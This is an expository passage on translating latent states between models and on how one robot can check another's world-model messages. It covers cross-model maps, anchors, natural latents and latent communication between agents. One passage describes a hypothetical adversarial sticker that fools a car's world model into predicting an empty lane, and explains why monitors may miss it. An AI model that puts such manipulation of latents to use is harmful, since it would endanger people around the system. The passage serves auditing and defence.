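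They also took vectors that switch the response language in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and converted them for use in the 9-billion-parameter version. The converted vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In two small Pythia models, a probe trained on the smaller one was about as accurate on translated latents as a probe trained directly on the larger one.

Chen and colleagues trained their maps in both directions at once, penalizing any change in a latent after it was translated to the other model and back. Going from the smaller Gemma to the larger and back raised the smaller model's prediction error by less than 1%. But when the larger model continued from the translated latents, its error was 39% higher than normal. An auditor should therefore not accept a map just because the round trip works. Any invertible matrix passes that test when paired with its inverse,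 even if it mistranslates every concept.

### Which layer corresponds to which

To map between two models, researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. In the Breakout simulator DIAMOND, a linear probe could find the ball from activations at the bottleneck but not from those in a later layer, so a map from the wrong layer could make a shared concept look absent. Many researchers match layers by relative depth, for example by pairing the middle layers of both models.

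*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to match a source model's layers to a target model's. For each target layer, the method, MATCHA, computes a weighted average of all the source layers, with weights that depend on the input. Another network then translates this average into the target's coordinates. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven language models, each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the translations worse.

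For models of similar size, a translated latent's nearest neighbour was correct 83% of the time, compared with 73% when matching by relative depth. The benefit for probes was smaller. A probe that detects false answers to trivia questions reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 on translated latents, against 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues chose the best probe on its own model before applying it to the translations. Because MATCHA is nonlinear, an auditor would also have to translate every latent rather than convert the probe once.

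### Describing a state by its similarity to anchors

R3L, which describes game states by their cosine similarities to reference observations, is one use of an idea that Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) to avoid fitting a map. With K reference examples, called anchors, the description of a state z is

r(z) = (cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, a_K)).

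Both models must process the same anchors, or examples known to correspond, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* calls parallel anchors. The method therefore still needs paired states, but a probe trained on these K similarities in one model can be applied directly to another.

If run A has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them. Run B is rotated by a quarter turn, so the state is at (−4, 3) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the similarities are the same. An uneven stretch does change them. Applying W = diag(2, 1) to run A's state and anchors gives similarities of 0.83 and 0.55.

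Cosine similarity also discards length. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same description, whatever the anchors, so a probe could not tell whether the ball was 5 or 10 units from the origin. A trained model's latents have many more coordinates, which may preserve this distance in other ways, but the example shows that descriptions can match between runs and still lack the concept being probed. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that other similarity functions could give other invariances, and that the effect of anchor choice needs more research.

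*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) points out that the description can contain less when anchors duplicate one another or cover the data poorly. It replaces single examples with learned mixtures of paired examples, and cosine similarity with a whitened inner product. In its basic form, this product is zᵀΣ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance of the latents. Its value stays the same under any invertible linear map, because Σ changes along with the latents. It also keeps the length information that cosine similarity discards. Like CCA, however, it is sensitive to noise in directions where the latents vary little.

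*ReLATE* (2026) learns the anchors directly as vectors in each model's latent space, using paired images and texts. Other researchers have gone back to fitting a map. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes a 2023 method that typically uses 100 to 500 anchors to estimate a linear map and a shift. Ricciardi and colleagues used a map of this kind to connect game-playing agents.

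The closest application to world models is *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026), which studies networks that predict physical and mathematical systems, including a double pendulum. It compares each network's similarities to the anchors with those computed from the true system. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables, three anchors were enough for a fairly reliable estimate of the agreement. When the network and the true system used different anchors, the agreement fell to about zero, as expected. The agreement also varied along a trajectory and between types of network. These comparisons do not test whether a probe trained on one forecaster works on another.

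### Untested on world models

The results from Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Pythia have not been repeated on world models. Tsatsos's experiment would be the easiest to repeat. A developer could train a probe for the ball's position, fine-tune the world model on new scenes, and then measure the unchanged probe's error on the fine-tuned model, separately for old and new scenes.

AUROC would not be enough for such a test because it only measures ranking. Correct ranking is enough for a detector of harmful requests, but a robot needs the ball's actual position. If the update shifted every reading by 10 cm, the robot would miss the ball despite a perfect AUROC. A few frames with known positions could correct a constant shift, but not one that varies with the lighting or the position of the arm.

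World models also have predicted latents, which the language-model studies did not need to consider. A map fitted on encoded frames may fail on a rollout if the predicted latents drift away from the encoder's. In TD-MPC2, the drift was large after ten steps when the model started from images. To convert a probe for use on rollouts, the auditor would need paired rollouts in which both models start from the same scene and predict the effects of the same actions. These pairs may be harder to get than giving two language models the same sentence, because two robots may have different joints and no shared list of actions.

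No one has tested the displacement rule for the same kind of concept. An experimenter could convert one world model's direction for "ball further right" into another model's coordinates, add it to that model's latent and check whether the later predictions change as intended. Francisco and colleagues' edits to TD-MPC2 mostly failed to predict the simulator's response even within a single model, so an experimenter would need to show that the edit works in the first model before attributing a failure in the second to the conversion.

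## When one agent must check another agent's latent state

Most of the comparisons so far used recorded inputs, and the experimenter had time to study the result, but a robot may have only seconds to check another robot's latent state. In a warehouse, for example, robots A and B might come from different companies. Robot A is at the corner of an aisle, and its world model predicts that the aisle will stay clear for the next five seconds. It sends this prediction to robot B as a latent vector. Robot B can't see round the corner and has to decide whether to drive in.

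The vector could mislead B in two ways. It might not represent a clear aisle, or it might represent one while a pallet is lying on the floor. A correct translation of A's latents rules out only the first error. If A's camera missed the pallet, B would correctly learn that A predicts a clear aisle, but that prediction would be false.

### Three ways to check the message

Robot B can share A's coordinates, fit a map from A's coordinates to its own, or ignore the vector and test measurable predictions instead.

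| Route | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinates | The same encoder on both robots, and a tested probe for "clear" | Anything the encoder fails to represent, and false predictions |
| Fitted map | Access to both robots' latents, paired states and a tested probe | Concepts the map loses, situations unlike the pairs, and false predictions |
| Decoded predictions or outcomes | A measurable claim, and a sensor to check it | Rare failures, and errors that appear only after B has driven in |

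Sharing coordinates is the simplest option while the robots are running, but both companies have to use the same encoder weights and update them together. Both robots also share the encoder's blind spots. If the encoder gives a sheet of glass the same latent as empty floor, no probe on either robot can detect the glass.

A fitted map lets each company keep its own encoder. B uses the map to translate A's vector, then applies its own probe for "clear". B has to test the probe on predicted latents as well as on encoded camera frames.

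To test A's predictions against outcomes, B needs a claim that a sensor can check, such as that a laser scan of the aisle will find nothing within ten metres for the next five seconds. A's decoder could supply such a claim, or a separately trained readout could if A uses a JEPA. B can compare these claims with later measurements and build a record of A's reliability without reading A's latents.

That record is weak evidence about rare failures. Even after 300 correct predictions in a row, B can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only if future situations resemble the tested ones. B should also score predictions for blocked aisles separately, because if 99% of aisles are clear, a model that always predicts "clear" is right 99% of the time.

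### What an R² of 0.891 can hide

A map's average accuracy doesn't show whether it preserved "clear". The map between the two JEPA models that saw the same toys from different sides had an R² of 0.891, so it left 10.9% of the variance unexplained. Each latent had 384 coordinates scaled to variance 1, so the unexplained part equals the variance of about 42 whole coordinates (0.109 × 384 ≈ 42).

If the error is spread evenly, B would get every coordinate with a typical error of 0.33 standard deviations, and many probes would still work. At the other extreme, the map could reproduce 342 directions perfectly and lose the other 42, and R² would be the same.

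The map can lose a rare concept with almost no effect on R². Suppose obstructions appear in 1% of frames and shift B's latent by 3 units along one direction, where the latents otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. A probe on B's own latents would rank an obstructed frame above a clear one about 98% of the time. But the shift adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² ≈ 0.09 to the total variance of 384. If the map lost the shift and nothing else, R² would fall by about 0.0002.

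*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that exchange internal states, makes a similar point about compressed messages. A numerically accurate copy may preserve irrelevant information, while a rougher summary may keep exactly the evidence the receiver needs. Liu therefore recommends judging messages by how much they help with the task rather than by reconstruction error alone.

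For the robots, this means testing the map on obstructions directly. A random sample of 2,000 paired frames would contain about 20 obstructions. Even if B's probe detected all 20 after translation, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require staging about 300 obstructions and detecting every one.

### Who supplies the pairs, and what happens outside them

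If A's developer chooses the paired states, it may leave out glass, darkness or people crouching, even without meaning to mislead. In the Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues recommend that both the evaluators and those who define the test conditions be independent. The warehouse's operator could position both robots, stage the obstructions and keep some pairs secret for the final test.

Pairs recorded in the warehouse come from places that both robots can see, but B needs the map for places that only A can see. A simulator could show both models any aisle, but the resulting map might not hold for real cameras.

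B can check whether a new vector from A lies unusually far from the vectors in the paired set. This would catch a large change, such as unfamiliar lighting, but probably not a pallet in a familiar aisle. With 384 standardised coordinates, a typical latent is about 19.6 units from the average, and an obstruction that shifts A's latents by 3 units would raise that distance only to about 19.8.

Because an update to A's encoder can invalidate the map, B should accept latents only from encoder versions for which it has a tested map. A's developer could also run a fixed set of images through each new version. If the latents for those images change, the map needs to be retested and perhaps refitted. As with the Atlantis cities, passing a test on old scenes doesn't guarantee passing on new ones, so the operator should keep adding images.

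### When a translation must exist

Testing a map shows that it worked on the cases tested. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another agent's internal variables. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same probabilistic predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those observations with different variables.

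The guarantee depends on two conditions. Mediation means that once we know the variable's value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone determines the variable. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 900 heads, we expect about 900 heads in the next 1,000 flips. Once we know the bias, the first set of flips doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. We can also estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either set alone, so redundancy holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell make the same argument for a biased die and treat its bias as an approximate natural latent.

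If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then by the theorem it must be a function of any variable Bob could use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain all the information the two batches share, and this includes the bias because it can be worked out from either batch.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. A copy of X₁ satisfies mediation, as does a copy of X₂, so Bob could be using either. Alice's concept can be a function of each copy only if each observation determines it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

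They work out the approximate case for a simpler concept, whether the first batch had mostly heads. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, someone who has seen the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The actual value is about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

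"Mostly heads" is not a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both give mostly heads, so even once we know a coin gives mostly heads, the exact count in the first batch helps predict the second. An agent that tracks the bias can therefore tell another agent which side is more common, but one that tracks only the more common side can't supply the bias.

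These conditions are hard to meet in the warehouse. If X₁ and X₂ are the two robots' views, "there is a pallet in the aisle" is redundant only if each view reveals the pallet, so the guarantee fails when B needs A's help. We could instead let X₁ be the aisle now and X₂ the aisle two seconds later. A stationary pallet would appear in both, but a person who steps out from behind a shelf would not. Even if B's model has a variable for pallets, B doesn't know its current value for an aisle it can't see.

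There may also be no natural latent. Suppose two noisy detectors each report "clear" or "blocked" equally often and agree 90% of the time. No informative variable can be determined with certainty from the first report alone and also from the second alone, so none satisfies redundancy exactly. If we use the first detector's report as the variable, the second detector's report still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

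Trained models meet the theorem's assumptions only roughly, if at all. Two robots rarely make identical predictions, and a network's latent isn't guaranteed to satisfy mediation. The theorem also requires the agents to divide the world into observations in the same way. When it applies, it shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The translation may also be nonlinear, for example if one agent stores the coin's bias as a probability and the other as the logarithm of the odds.

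### Agents that already exchange hidden states

Some language-model agents already send each other internal vectors instead of text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Interlat, in which one model writes a plan and sends the last-layer vectors it produced while writing to a second model, which acts on them. A small trained adapter converts the vectors for the receiver. The table shows how often the receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, completed simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark.

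| What the receiver got | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the current task | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Vectors for a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Vectors after a random rotation | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |

The correct vectors gave a clear advantage on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they did only half a percentage point better than random vectors with matching statistics, so there is little evidence that their content mattered. Training explicitly rewarded the receiver for responding differently to vectors from the wrong task, which may account for part of the drop when the researchers swapped messages.

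When Du and colleagues left out the adapter, success on familiar tasks fell to 4%, even though both models belonged to the Qwen family. With an adapter, a LLaMA receiver trained on Qwen's vectors reached 71% on both kinds of task. Different models can therefore exchange useful vectors after training. But Du and colleagues measured task success and did not test whether the receiver could detect a false message.

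Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested more directly whether a receiver uses what a message contains. They distinguished between information that someone could decode from a message and information that changes the receiver's answer. For each maths problem, they compared the receiver's accuracy when it was given the correct message, a message about another problem, and no message. The difference in accuracy between the first two conditions measures how much the message's specific content helps.

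| Model and test | Effect of the correct message | Effect of another problem's message | Added by specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

All values are percentage points. In the first row, the message's total effect was close to zero because its content helped but receiving any message at all hurt. In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and the confidence interval for specific content in the last row includes zero.

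Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate its own message using a similar amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this message worked about as well as the sender's, so relevant content doesn't always require a second agent. The warehouse operator could run a similar test by replacing A's message about a clear aisle with one about a blocked aisle. If B's decision doesn't change, B is not using the message to judge whether the aisle is clear.

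These experiments cover few combinations of models. Of the 18 works in Liu's survey, 12 assume that sender and receiver are the same model. Liu warns that an adapter trained for one pair of models, task or context length may not work for another. The number of adapters also grows quickly, since ten robots would need 90 one-way adapters. If each robot instead translated to and from a common space, 20 would be enough, but every message would then depend on that space preserving the right concepts.

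A message can also change in transit. A signed cryptographic digest, a short code computed from the message's contents, can reveal this. Liu calls message integrity "necessary but not sufficient", because a genuine sender can still transmit a harmful state. The survey suggests pairing each latent with a short readable statement and tying the two together. A could send "aisle 4 clear until 10:32:05" with its vector, which would give B a claim to test even if B couldn't interpret the vector.

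### What an audit should examine

In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) argues that latents complicate audits because their coordinates have no direct physical meaning. In one hypothetical attack, someone puts a sticker on a road sign. The altered image pushes a self-driving car's latent state into a region where the model predicts an empty lane, and the car moves into oncoming traffic. Parmar notes that testing the final perception module might not reveal the problem.

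Parmar recommends training models to keep some latent dimensions physically interpretable, so that a monitor can check limits such as maximum speed. Parmar also recommends that the monitor stop a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. These measures might not catch the sticker, because an empty lane is physically possible and the model could be confidently wrong. Adversarial testing before deployment, which Parmar also calls for, addresses the scenario more directly.

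The Stanford brief puts more weight on physical tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators should ask whether a learned environment is valid for its intended use. They find no existing benchmark adequate for safety-critical deployment, and want existing rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. They also warn that a public agency may have to rely on a vendor's own simulator to test that vendor's product. These checks require access to realistic test conditions, but not aligned latents.

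*World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 Stanford Law School post, applies the brief to contracts, audits and accident investigations. It calls for a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred, what it did and which model version it used. For a latent world model, this record would be of little use without the matching encoder and a tested probe or decoder.

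Some AI safety researchers have more ambitious hopes for interpretability. They argue that if people could read and edit an advanced system's world model, they could define its goals in terms of real objects instead of sensor readings. This would be easier if different systems converged on the same natural concepts, or if a world model stored all its knowledge in one consistent format, so that decoding the format would reveal many concepts at once.

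Neither condition is certain. A model could contain several versions of "clear", such as "no object detected" and "wide enough for this robot", and an auditor might find the wrong one. Current language models also don't seem to store each fact in one place. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Even a perfectly readable world model wouldn't show an auditor what a system will try to do, because it only contains the system's predictions.

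### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The strongest argument against relying on aligned latents is that B often doesn't need them. B can drive slowly to the corner and look. The operator can install a sensor in the aisle or judge A by its record. Checking A's latents becomes more valuable when a test is dangerous, when the outcome comes too late, or when A's record contains too few obstructions to be informative.

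Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe a world model that underestimates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model learns to drive too fast, and it still scores well if developers test it in the same model. Similarly, if two robots use the same encoder and it can't represent glass, their agreement that an aisle is clear adds little evidence that it is.

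The benefit of a second check depends on how often both checks fail at once. Suppose two robots each have their own view of an aisle, and each misses 5% of obstructions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstruction 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 2.6%, and if they always miss the same obstructions, it is 5%.

Different encoders, training data and sensors may therefore provide a better check, even if they make the latents harder to translate. The evidence is limited. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixed groups of language-model agents made less correlated errors, but did not measure this themselves. Different models could still share a weakness if their developers used similar data. Using a second model also delays B by adding false alarms. If each robot wrongly reports an obstruction in 2% of clear aisles, independently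 of the other, and B stops whenever either reports one, B would stop in about 4% of clear aisles.

When B applies its probe to A's translated vector, the evidence still comes entirely from A's camera and encoder. B gets an independent check only if it encodes an observation of its own. If the two readings disagree, B should stop. Engineers can then give both encoders the same recorded image of the aisle and use the map to check whether A's encoder missed the pallet or the translation lost it.
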